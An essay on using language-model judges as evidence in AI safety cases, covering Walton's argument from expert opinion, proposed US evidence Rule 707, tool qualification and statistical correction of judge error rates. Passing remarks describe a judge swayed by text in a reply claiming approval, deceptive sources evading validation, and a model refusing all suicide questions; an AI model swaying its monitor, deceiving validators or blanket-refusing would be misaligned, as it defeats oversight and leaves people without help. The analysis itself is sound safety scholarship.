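# AI Model Judgments as Expert Testimony in Safety Cases

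## Safety cases, model judges and the argument from expert opinion

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems need one before they can be approved. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins trace the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. They trace its theory to the 1990s, when researchers at the University of York and at Adelard, a safety consultancy, built on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal logic. They also looked for evidence that safety cases improve safety, and found little beyond interviews, literature reviews and detailed anecdotes.

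AI developers came to safety cases late. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presented them as one way for companies building the most capable models to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still describe the debate as young. In September 2026 OpenAI, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the processes the company had introduced.

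*Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering* (Yuan and Kelly, 2011) gives the example of a hospital device that delivers radiation. The claim is that the dose will never exceed a certain intensity. The argument is that a mechanical interlock limits the beam. The evidence is test results showing that the interlock works. Without the argument, a regulator would have the test results but no explanation of why they bear on a patient's safety.

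Even the test results in that case depend partly on opinion, because people chose the tests and judged that the engineers had run them properly. If a regulator asks how anyone knows that, Yuan and Kelly expect the developer to appeal to the testers' experience. They expect much the same answer when the evidence is a mathematical proof about the software, because such proofs are complex and easy to get wrong.

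In AI, the judgment is often easier to see. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model's capabilities and risks) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The card's biology assessment includes an estimate, based on graders' opinion, that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days.

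### Where a model's judgment comes in

Until recently the opinions in a safety case all belonged to people. Language models now supply some of them, at four points.

The most common use of a model judge is grading test outputs. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a test of whether a model did the right thing with a given input. A simple program can count refusals, but refusing is often the wrong thing to do. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It would score well on a count of refusals but fail to point anyone towards human help. Judging whether a reply is good requires reading it, and a developer with thousands of replies to grade may use another model to do so. According to Ryan, Anthropic advises checking such graders against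 human experts.

Models also classify harms. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it is, and how urgently a person should look at it. On one model, Claude Fable 5, these labels caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged. That classifier was also prompt-based, so the 78% measures agreement between two automated systems and is weaker evidence of how often either was right.

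A third use comes earlier, in drafting the hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways in which a system could cause harm. An engineer might give a model the description of a portable insulin pump and ask what could go wrong. Yuan and Kelly borrow a list of eight such hazards from a software engineering textbook, including an overdose, a flat battery and a part breaking off inside the patient. Everything later in the safety case depends on this list, because engineers don't design defences against hazards they haven't identified. Yuan and Kelly attribute a 1993 accident in Warsaw to an undiscovered hazard. A Lufthansa Airbus landed in a thunderstorm, tilted by a crosswind so that it came down on one wheel. Its software allowed braking only when both wheels were on the ground, so the brakes stayed off for about nine seconds and the aircraft ran off the runway into an earth bank.

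Finally, an assessor can have a model review the safety case itself by pasting in the finished argument and asking which claims lack support. In 2011, Yuan and Kelly wished for a similar tool, a software agent that would give reviewers strategic advice.

These uses are likely to grow. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents, which are AI systems that alter tasks and environments to draw misbehaviour out of another model. It also sets out a plan to make these agents' audits a core source of evidence for the company's safety cases.

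### Walton's scheme

When a safety case leans on somebody's say-so, its reader faces an old problem. Logic textbooks traditionally listed the appeal to authority among the fallacies, yet nobody can get through a working week without relying on doctors, engineers or accountants. The philosopher Douglas Walton thought that many such appeals were reasonable and that the task was to tell them from the bad ones. Walton (1997), in *Appeal to Expert Opinion*, supplied a method, built on a scheme, which is a template for a common form of reasoning. The argument from expert opinion has two premises and a conclusion:

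- Major premise: source E is an expert in a domain, D, and the claim A belongs to that domain.
- Minor premise: E asserts that A is true.
- Conclusion: A may plausibly be taken to be true.

The word "plausibly" marks the argument as defeasible, meaning that a reader may accept the conclusion for now but must be ready to give it up when new information comes in. A 2008 version of the scheme drops the word and concludes that A is true, though Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, insists that the inference is still defeasible. The older wording is better for a safety case because readers will often encounter the conclusion several pages away from the premises.

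With the scheme come six critical questions, the standard challenges that anyone relying on an expert should be able to meet:

- Expertise: "How credible is E as an expert source?" Does this source really know the subject, and how well?
- Field: "Is E an expert in the field that A is in?" A fine cardiologist may know nothing about bridges.
- Opinion: "What did E assert that implies A?" The expert's actual words may fall short of the claim somebody has hung on them.
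- Trustworthiness: "Is E personally reliable as a source?" An expert can know the truth and still shade it, or be careless in reporting it.
- Consistency: "Is A consistent with what other experts assert?" If others in the field disagree, one opinion settles little.
- Backup evidence: "Is E's assertion based on evidence?" The expert should be able to point to something other people can examine.

In Walton's basic account, asking any of these questions suspends the conclusion until someone gives an adequate answer, and each good answer strengthens the argument. Who must answer, and whether merely asking is enough to suspend the conclusion, varies by question. The six are not exhaustive. Walton lists three further questions under expertise, about whether the expert is biased, honest and conscientious. These could also fit under trustworthiness, since in Walton's own worked example an expert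 fails the trustworthiness question because he has lied in the past.

Walton applies the method to a kouros, a statue of a standing nude youth in the ancient Greek style, which the J. Paul Getty Museum bought for seven million dollars in 1985. Doubts about its authenticity soon followed. Stanley Margolis, a geologist, examined the surface and found that magnesium had leached out of the stone. He concluded that this could only have happened over many centuries, and so the statue could not be a forgery. Margolis was an expert, the question lay in his field, and he had evidence. But in the 1990s Miriam Kastner, a marine chemist, produced the same kind of change in a laboratory, which showed that it did not require centuries.

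Kastner's result removed a reason for thinking the statue genuine, but it did not prove the statue a fake. According to Walton, the museum's label reads "Greek, about 530 BC, or modern forgery". Most successful challenges to an expert likewise remove the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. How serious that is depends on how much proof the situation requires.

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi argued in 2013 that arguments from expert opinion are weak even when their premises are true, citing studies in which experts did only slightly better than chance. Walton replies that Mizrahi reduced the scheme to the single premise that an expert says something is so, and left out the critical questions that make the scheme usable. This seems to answer only part of the objection. The questions may exclude people who lack real expertise, but if the remaining experts are still often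 wrong, the conclusion remains weak. The dispute is partly about experts' track records, which vary by field. Many human experts take long examinations to qualify, but it is rare for anyone to score their later judgments at work systematically. If the right answers are already known, a developer can score a language model on thousands of such judgments in an afternoon.

Walton concludes that it is generally a mistake to trust experts, even though people have to rely on them. He worries about a halo effect, in which lay readers defer too readily and a clever arguer can make anyone who questions the expert look presumptuous. A list of questions gives lay readers a respectable way to challenge the expert.

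### Schemes in safety engineering

Yuan and Kelly, both computer scientists at York, applied this way of thinking to computer system safety in 2011. Engineers already had good notations for drawing a safety case, such as Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which diagrams the links between goals, strategies, context and evidence. But a neat diagram can contain a bad argument, and the notations gave little help to anyone who wanted to challenge one. Yuan and Kelly wrote that safety arguments too often used the wrong reasons, drew the wrong conclusion or left out key evidence.

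A scheme's template lists every premise an argument needs, so an engineer building the argument can see which ones are missing. Its critical questions show a reviewer where the finished argument is likely to be weak. Yuan and Kelly contrast using schemes with looking for fallacies, which can only begin once the flawed argument exists and risks condemning forms of reasoning that are often good.

They used Walton's argument from expert opinion to show what an argument scheme looks like, then proposed ten schemes of their own for safety work. Expert opinion is not among the ten, but it enters as the answer to a critical question about some other kind of evidence, such as whether the testing was done well. Expertise probably enters most safety cases this way, with many appealing to authority but few saying so.

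Yuan and Kelly's best illustration is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire in the air over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people on board. The aircraft's safety case had listed a fuel leak as a hazard and rated it "Improbable", based on past accident data. Yuan and Kelly set this out as an argument from historical data and attach five questions to it, drawing on criticisms from the official inquiry. These include whether the incident database might have missed small leaks, whether other sources agree with it, and whether anyone had modified the aircraft since. The RAF had modified it to allow refuelling in flight. Yuan and Kelly suggest that asking such questions might have prevented the accident. They may be right, but the questions are easier to think of after reading the inquiry's report, and their paper proposes a method with worked examples but does not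 test whether reviewers who use schemes catch more errors.

### Expert opinion and position to know

The maintenance staff were one of the sources that contradicted the Nimrod database. They thought that fuel couplings leaked far more often than the generic data suggested, and their opinion carried weight because they worked on the aircraft.

Argumentation theorists call this an argument from position to know. Its premise is that E had access to the facts and says A, and its conclusion is A. E does not have to be an expert. For example, a tenant who says that the lift broke down on Tuesday needs to have been in the building and to be honest, but she doesn't need an engineering degree. If she adds that the lift broke down because the governor rope had worn through, having been there is not enough, and her listener should start asking Walton's questions.

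The two forms are easy to confuse because the same witness often provides both. A mechanic might report a leak she saw and give an opinion about its cause. Her report of the leak can be accurate even if she is wrong about the cause.

### The running example: 10,000 replies

Suppose a company wants to release a chat assistant to the public. Its safety case includes the claim that fewer than 1% of the assistant's replies are harmful. To support the claim, the company collects 10,000 replies and gives them to a model judge, which is a language model together with its prompt, settings and rubric (the written guide to what counts as harmful). The assistant is the judged system. The judge returns a verdict of "harmful" or "harmless" for each reply. Fewer than 100 verdicts are "harmful", and the company cites this result as evidence.

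In the safety case this might take up one line: automated evaluation of 10,000 replies found a harm rate below 1%. Put into Walton's scheme, it becomes longer and less comfortable:

- The model judge is an expert at telling harmful replies from harmless ones.
- The model judge labelled fewer than 100 of the 10,000 replies harmful.
- So, plausibly, fewer than 1% of the assistant's replies are harmful.

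The company wrote down the second premise and left out the first. That is the kind of gap the template is good at exposing. (The reconstruction also assumes that a model can testify at all, which is open to dispute.)

The company can do without the first premise, that the judge is an expert, only for judgments about what a reply contains. For these it can use an argument from position to know, because the judge had every reply in front of it. Access to the text is nearly all it takes to tell whether a reply names a drug and gives a dose in milligrams. Whether that dose would injure the person who asked is a medical question. Judging a reply "harmful" also takes expertise, so the company has to defend its choice of judge as an expert.

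A reviewer using Walton's list would first ask how well the judge identifies harmful replies, and whether it does so equally well in fields as different as drug doses, weapons and conversations with frightened teenagers. The reviewer would also want the exact wording of the rubric and an explanation of how 10,000 separate labels support a claim about all the assistant's replies, including future ones. If the judge and the assistant come from the same developer, or are the same model, the reviewer would ask whether the judge is partial. A second judge might label the replies differently. For any single verdict, somebody should be able to say what in the reply led to it.

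None of these questions shows that the assistant is dangerous. But nobody at the company has read the 10,000 replies, so if the judge's verdicts are unreliable, the company has no other evidence for the 1% claim.

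## Whether a model's output is testimony or an instrument reading

Walton's scheme starts from a source that asserts something. A thermometer doesn't assert anything in the way a doctor does, yet people rely on thermometers more readily than on most doctors. If a model judge is more like the thermometer, the company with the 10,000 replies should show that its judge works as an instrument instead of arguing that it is an expert.

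Treating a model's output as testimony requires different evidence from treating it as an instrument reading. People trust an instrument because somebody has validated it, by showing that it measures the right thing, and calibrated it, by comparing its readings with a known standard and correcting the difference. (For a model judge, calibration usually has a narrower meaning, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right.) They trust a witness because they think she is competent and honest, and if they doubt it, they can cross-examine her to look for gaps and contradictions.

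### From a thermometer to a written opinion

A thermometer should read 0°C in melting ice and 100°C in boiling water at sea level. One that does will probably also be right at 37°C, because the liquid inside expands at a nearly steady rate. People can rely on its readings without considering whether it is honest.

A trained harm classifier is a model that engineers have trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a reply is to be harmful, as a number such as 0.93. Like the thermometer, it normally gives the same number for the same input, and a company can check it against replies whose labels it already knows. But replies don't lie along a line as temperatures do, and a classifier that gets two replies right may get a third, very similar one wrong. Ice also melts at 0°C whatever anyone thinks, whereas the labels are the judgments of people who read the replies, so the classifier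 is an instrument whose scale was set by testimony.

A company that uses a general model with a rubric writes the model's instructions in English. It can still check the verdicts against labelled replies, so it can still treat them as instrument readings, but this judge has some of the weaknesses of a witness. It can misunderstand an instruction, and text inside the reply can sway it. For example, a reply containing the claim that it is safe and approved might get a more lenient label.

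A model's reasoned opinion is the kind of output least like an instrument reading. Suppose an engineer asks a model whether the alarms on an insulin pump are adequate and gets back two pages of argument. She has no set of similar pumps with known answers to test the model on. She can only weigh its reasons, as she would with a consultant's report, and ask more questions.

A model's opinion looks like testimony, but questioning a model is less useful than questioning a person in one respect and more useful in another. The model will explain its opinion on request, but the explanation may not describe how it reached that opinion, and the model may abandon the opinion if the questioner sounds annoyed. A human expert risks prison for lying under oath and loss of future work for carelessness, while a model faces neither risk. However, an engineer can ask a model the same question a thousand times,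 with slightly different wording and no memory of the earlier answers, which a barrister cannot do with a human witness.

Whether to treat an output as testimony or as an instrument reading therefore depends more on the task than on the model. The same model could label replies that have known answers and also write about the insulin pump, where there are no known answers to check against. The labels need an error rate, but someone who knows about pumps needs to read the writing about the pump.

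### Whether a witness must be able to answer for its words

Some philosophers think that the testimony reading fails whatever the model's error rate. When a person tells you something, she vouches for it, and you can blame her if it turns out to be false. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow (2025) argues that nobody can hold a machine responsible for its actions or, for the same reasons, for whether its outputs deserve belief. On this view, a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them.

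This would be awkward for the company in the running example. A line saying that automated evaluation found a harm rate below 1% has no speaker, so it isn't testimony unless someone at the company vouches for the 10,000 verdicts.

In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Miller (2020) contrast the standard view that only humans can testify with the notion of "quasi-testimony", which allows that a device can assert or testify under some conditions without pretending that it is a person. They note that machine assertion still differs from human assertion. For example, it is never playful or imaginative, and it keeps to contexts for which somebody programmed it. The second difference now fits general language models poorly, because they will answer questions about drug doses and bridge loads without anyone having prepared them for either. This makes them more like human witnesses, but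 it also makes it harder to know where their competence stops.

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, proposes three conditions for a separate category, "AI-testimony". The output must state a proposition, no other human may be directly involved in producing or delivering it, and it must strike the listener as similar to what a human would say. The third condition is of little use in a safety case, because a bare label of "harmful" might fail it while the same verdict in a polite paragraph would pass without being any more likely to be right.

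Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, argue that artificial speakers can, under certain conditions, perform speech acts such as asserting or promising. Billy Wheeler (2020) distinguishes testifiers from instruments by whether they can deceive. A sundial can be wrong but can't deceive anyone, whereas engineers can design a robot to deceive, so Wheeler counts some robots as testifiers. This is probably the most useful distinction in the debate for a safety assessor, because ordinary validation can miss a capacity for deception. An instrument that behaves well under test will usually behave well afterwards, but a source that can deceive might not.

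Sparrow's objection seems strongest where nobody has checked the model. If a model judge has correctly labelled 980 of 1,000 comparable replies, a reader has some reason to believe its next label even if nobody is accountable for it. Accountability adds a person with a motive to get the checking right and a duty to correct the record. A safety case can supply that person by naming someone who answers for the verdict, though this does not make the judge more accurate.

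### Rule 702 and proposed Rule 707

Courts have faced the same problem in practice. In *Machine Testimony*, Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, describes how American law applies safeguards to human assertions, including the hearsay rule and impeachment (attacking a witness's credibility), but struggles to fit machines into this system. Courts have treated machine output as hearsay, as physical evidence like a knife, or as the method behind a human expert's opinion. Roth finds the result incoherent, though not a complete failure.

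For human experts the federal rule is Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party that calls the expert must show that it is more likely than not that her testimony meets four requirements:

- It will help the judge or jury decide the case.
- It rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
- It applies those principles and methods reliably to the facts of the case.

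If an expert uses an AI system to reach her opinion, the court examines her reliance on it under this rule. The problem arises when a witness reports an AI system's conclusion and there is no expert. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a forthcoming article by Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, which gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it. According to Bellin, no rule directly prevents such testimony.

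The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed a new Rule 707 to close the gap. The draft published in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would have covered the same evidence from a human witness. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the committee's example of an AI diagnostic report that concludes a doctor missed a diagnosis. The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments such as thermometers and scales. It therefore treated some machine output as instrument readings and some as something close to expert testimony, but it didn't say where the boundary was.

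The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported more than 70 written comments and two hearings on proposed Rule 707. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI output often functions as expert testimony. The US Department of Justice had cast the only vote against publishing it, and Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the department then sent a 13-page letter arguing that existing rules were enough. National Law Review notes that the American Association for Justice feared the rule would cover evidence that courts admit every day, such as location data and surveillance footage. Others worried about the cost of hiring technical experts. WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argued that the text would let in more unreliable testimony instead of less.

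A submission to the January hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules objected, more basically, that Rule 702 uses the vocabulary of human expert witnesses, and that every judge would have to translate it for machines and algorithms. For the company's model judge, "sufficient facts" might mean that the model was given the whole conversation and not just the last reply. "Reliable application" might mean that the company ran the model with the same settings it had used in validation. It is less clear what the "principles" of a language model are.

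*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out in full the committee's May 2026 redraft. The redraft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", drops the exemption for simple instruments, and requires reasonable notice to the other side. It keeps the four requirements, and the main change is in how a party meets them. The party must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances the court may rely on other proof. The accompanying note suggests convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.

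This comes close to combining the two views, since the machine supplies something like an instrument reading and a human whom the other side can cross-examine testifies about it. When nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the note advises courts to find, in most cases, that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. But the party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the machine was trained and by establishing a low error rate, for example through validation studies. Nobody can yet fully explain the inner workings of a language model, so a party relying on one would probably need this exception in most cases.

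A safety assessor could apply much of the note unchanged. Under the note, courts should consider whether someone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case at hand, whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access to it, what records the system keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. But in court, the opposing party has a strong motive to find flaws, and the redraft's notice provision is meant to give that party a fair chance to do so. The reader of a safety case may be a regulator with many other files to review and little time to look for flaws.

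The committee did not recommend action on the redraft and instead put it to technology experts at its autumn meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), panelists there struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. The redraft defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing its environment. Read literally, this definition might cover a thermostat. By early November, Overley (2026) was reporting in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

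Bellin would instead treat AI statements as hearsay. Witnesses generally can't repeat in court what another person told them, and he would extend that bar to what an AI system "told" them, unless hearsay law provides a way to admit the statement. According to Furman's report, hearsay law may be a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Both sides accept that a machine's output may be unreliable in ways a jury can't see, but they disagree about which safeguards for human testimony to adapt.

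### Tool qualification

Safety engineers settled a version of this question for software long before language models, by treating software tools as instruments. A compiler or a test program can ruin a product even though it isn't part of it. Tool qualification means collecting evidence that such a tool is trustworthy enough for a particular job, so that engineers don't have to check all its output by other means.

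ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, covers this in its part 8. Engineers first ask whether a malfunction in the tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one. They then ask how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or catch the malfunction. The two answers determine which of three tool confidence levels applies, and a tool at the lowest level needs no qualification. The company's model judge would fall into the most demanding level, because passing a harmful reply is a failure to detect an error, and nothing downstream is likely to catch it since nobody else reads the replies.

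DO-330, the equivalent document in aviation, sets five levels of requirements for tools. The requirements are strictest for tools that could insert an error into the most critical flight software and less strict for those that could only miss one. But in critical software, a checking tool must meet stricter requirements when engineers use its output to justify cutting back on other checks. Most model judges are used this way, because people use them to avoid reading everything.

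Both standards assume that a tool behaves repeatably. DO-178B, the 1992 aviation standard from which DO-330 descends, explicitly limited qualification to deterministic tools, which give the same output for the same input in the same environment. A language model usually picks its words partly at random. Engineers can switch off most of this randomness, but the output of a model running on a provider's servers may still vary slightly, because the way the servers group requests can change the rounding in the arithmetic.

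Even a perfectly repeatable judge would be hard to qualify. Engineers can test an ordinary tool against its specification feature by feature, and a pass on one feature generally holds for similar inputs. "Flag harmful replies" is not a specification they can test this way. They can instead qualify the judge statistically. If it flags every one of 300 harmful replies drawn at random, they can say with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 1% of such replies. This is a respectable basis for trust, closer to how a laboratory treats its instruments than to how an engineer treats a compiler. But the figure applies only to the judge that was tested and to replies of the same sort as those in the sample.

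### Who the expert is

To say which judge took the test, the company has to decide who or what E, the expert, is in Walton's scheme. The bare model is a poor candidate, even though people recognise its name, because it has no fixed standard for what counts as harmful. The same model will label the same reply differently under a rubric that treats any mention of a drug dose as harmful and one that allows doses printed on the packet.

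Recent American litigation shows how much depends on the prompt. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes an engineer whom 3M hired as an expert witness after a fatal explosion in Houston. Midway through his deposition, he produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". An answer to that request does not show what ChatGPT would have said about the explosion if asked neutrally. In another case, against Shell Oil, a federal magistrate judge ordered an expert to hand over her AI prompts because they were part of her methodology. That order is on hold while the district judge reviews it. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) reports that rules proposed by Ontario's Civil Rules Committee would require parties to disclose the AI system, its training methods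 and the prompts.

The third candidate is the person who submits the result. Courts face this question when they decide whether a report that AI helped to write counts as the expert's own protected draft. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *Rule 26 Expert Discovery* (2026) gives the test as whether the expert substantially participated, or the AI supplied the facts, analysis or conclusion and the expert later adopted them. The same test works for a safety case. An engineer who uses the model's labels to find 200 doubtful replies, reads them and forms her own view is the expert, and the model is her tool. If she copies the model's harm rate into the report, the opinion is still the model's, even though she signed the report.

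For the 10,000 replies, then, the source is the whole model judge, including its prompt, rubric and settings, and changing any part changes the source. Suppose the company validates its judge in March, and the provider retires that version of the model in June. The company uses the same prompt with the successor, whose version number is only slightly different, and the measured harm rate falls from 1.2% to 0.8%. The harm rate alone can't show whether the assistant improved or the new judge is more lenient about medical advice.

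A human expert who takes a course in April is still the same witness in June, so her track record still applies. A model's track record does not carry over to its replacement, even if the replacement is better on average, because it may be worse on the kind of reply that matters most. The March validation supported the premise that one particular judge was competent, but a different judge produced the June verdicts. Changing a sentence in the rubric can also mean that the earlier validation no longer applies. The company can limit the damage by using a fixed version of the judge, and by running the old and new judges on the same labelled replies before it switches. It has to make this comparison before the provider withdraws the old judge.

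## What a verdict asserts and what follows from it

Walton's opinion question is what E asserted that implies A. With a human expert, the answer is usually a sentence in a report. The company's model judge produced 10,000 short assertions, each about a single reply.

Suppose the judge flags 120 of the 10,000 replies this time, instead of fewer than 100. Its verdict of "harmless" on reply 4,217 asserts at most that this reply does not break the rubric. A script added up the labels to get 120, and an engineer then wrote the claim that fewer than 1% of the assistant's replies are harmful. Nobody prompted the judge to estimate the harm rate, and it gave no estimate.

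To infer the claim from the labels, the company has to assume that breaking the rubric amounts to being harmful, that the sampled replies resemble the ones real users will get, and that the judge flags replies about as often as they are harmful. Each assumption can fail while the other two hold.

### Rubric, harm and deployment

A safety judge often answers a narrower question than "is this harmful?" In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), the judge sees the harmful behaviour that the original request was meant to elicit, then decides whether the reply refuses and whether it provides operationally useful harmful content. This rubric makes sense for requests about weapons, but a judge using it would be right to pass a reply that tells a suicidal teenager to stop making a fuss, because that reply contains nothing operationally useful. A rubric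 can also be too broad. A rule against naming dangerous chemical mixtures would flag the warning on a bottle of bleach.

The judge has made no mistake in these cases, so measuring its mistakes won't reveal the problem. Comparing its verdicts with people's may not reveal it either if they follow the same rubric. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose a statistical test for certifying language models in *Noisy but Valid*, and warn that a certificate holds only relative to the human labels behind it, including any bias in them. The company therefore needs a separate argument, from people who know the harms, that the rubric describes those harms.

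Generalising from the sample to deployment involves some random error, but not much. If exactly 1% of replies were harmful, most random samples of 10,000 would contain between 80 and 120 harmful ones. The source of the replies is a more serious problem. If the company collected them in a trial with adult volunteers, it can learn little from them about long conversations with teenagers or about users who try to get round the safeguards. Collecting another 10,000 from the same trial would not change that. The company could limit its claim to replies like those in the trial, and argue separately that deployment will resemble the trial.

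A harm rate also doesn't show how severe the harmful replies are or how many there are. A fatal drug dose and a crude insult each count as one harmful reply. If the assistant sends a million replies a day, a harm rate of 0.9% means 9,000 of them are harmful.

### From the flagged rate to the true rate

The judge can make two kinds of error: passing a harmful reply or flagging a harmless one. Its sensitivity is the share of truly harmful replies that it flags, and its specificity is the share of truly harmless replies that it passes. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 misses one harmful reply in five. With a specificity of 0.995, it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 200.

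Flags therefore come from two places: harmful replies that the judge catches and harmless replies that it flags by mistake.

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction formula:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

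The formula works only if sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, because otherwise the judge is no better than chance. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

The company's flagged rate is 120 out of 10,000, or 0.012. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.995, the true rate is 0.007 / 0.795, or 0.88%. Other error rates give very different answers from the same 120 flags:

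| Sensitivity | Specificity | True harm rate | Harmful replies caught | Harmful replies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.995 | 0.88% | 70 | 18 | 50 |
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.25% | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.50 | 0.995 | 1.41% | 71 | 71 | 49 |

The claim is true in the first two rows and false in the third. The company cannot tell from the verdicts which row it is in, because they do not contain the error rates. With a specificity of 0.988, the judge would flag about 120 replies from an assistant that never said anything harmful.

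The company's earlier result, with fewer than 100 flags, has the same weakness. A low count can mean that the judge misses harmful replies. Ninety flags from a judge with a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.999 imply a harm rate of 1.6%. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* describes a real case in which a simple string-matching detector labelled under 1% of replies unsafe because it missed most of the unsafe ones.

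Overall accuracy would not have exposed such a detector. The judge in the first row of the table labels 99.3% of the replies correctly, and a program that labelled every reply "harmless" would be correct on 99.1% of them.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The company has to estimate the two error rates by running the judge on replies that people have already labelled. If the judge flags 160 of 200 harmful replies and 5 of 1,000 harmless ones, the results are the 0.80 and 0.995 in the table's first row. Where the labelled replies should come from, and whether the error rates carry over to other replies, are questions about the judge's competence in a field.

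Five false alarms is a small number to base a safety case on, because a different thousand harmless replies might easily have produced two or nine. With two false alarms, the estimated specificity would be 0.998 and the estimated true harm rate 1.25%. With nine, they would be 0.991 and 0.38%.

Lee and colleagues work out a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Write p for the flagged rate among n replies, t for the corrected true rate, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of labelled harmful and harmless replies. Then:

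variance of t = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. The company's interval runs from about 0.3% to 1.5%. Lee and colleagues' adjustment for small samples changes it to 0.1% to 1.4%. If the company knew the error rates exactly, the interval would be 0.6% to 1.1%.

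About four fifths of the variance comes from the specificity term, because nearly all the replies are harmless, so a tiny change in the false alarm rate produces many extra flags. Having the judge grade another million replies would narrow the interval only to between 0.3% and 1.4%. The company would do better to have people label more harmless replies.

Leaving out the correction is worse. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Ordinary 95% intervals around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values of that accuracy. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

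Feng and colleagues start from the claim and work out how few flags would support it. An assistant with a harm rate of exactly 1% would draw about 130 flags from this judge, 80 correct and 50 false alarms. The company's count must be below 130 by a margin that allows for chance, both in the 10,000 replies and in the measured error rates. To keep the risk of certifying an unsafe assistant at about 5%, their formula sets the limit at roughly 88 flags. The limit would be about 110 if the company knew the error rates exactly, and Feng and colleagues call the loss of statistical power from having to estimate them the "Oracle Gap". A count of 120 flags would not support the claim under either limit, even though it gives a best estimate of 0.88% for the harm rate. The method relies on approximations that Feng and colleagues say may be imprecise when failures are rare, as they are here.

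### Whether the judge is worth using

If people have to label replies anyway, the company may not need the judge. Both papers derive conditions under which a corrected judge is more informative than using the same number of human labels on a random sample. The company's figures meet neither condition, so it would do better with human labels alone. A judge with a specificity of 0.999 would be worth using, but at 0.995 the false alarms add more noise than the extra replies remove. Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two replies is better, and human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than any of them. On a different benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini did well enough to be worth using.

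Prediction-powered inference uses human labels on a small random sample to correct the judge's figure for a much larger one. The judge labels both samples, and the company adjusts the judge's rate on the large sample by the difference between the judge's and people's rates on the small one. Suppose people find 11 harmful replies among 1,000, while the judge flags 15 of the same 1,000. The judge has overstated the rate by 0.4 percentage points, so if it flags 1.2% of the larger sample, the company subtracts 0.4 points and gets 0.8%.

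A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge's verdicts affect the estimate. It starts from the human figure, here 1.1%, and adds a weight times the difference between the judge's rates on the large and small samples, here 1.2% minus 1.5%. A weight of 0.6 gives 0.92%. If the judge is nearly useless, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate stays close to the human figure.

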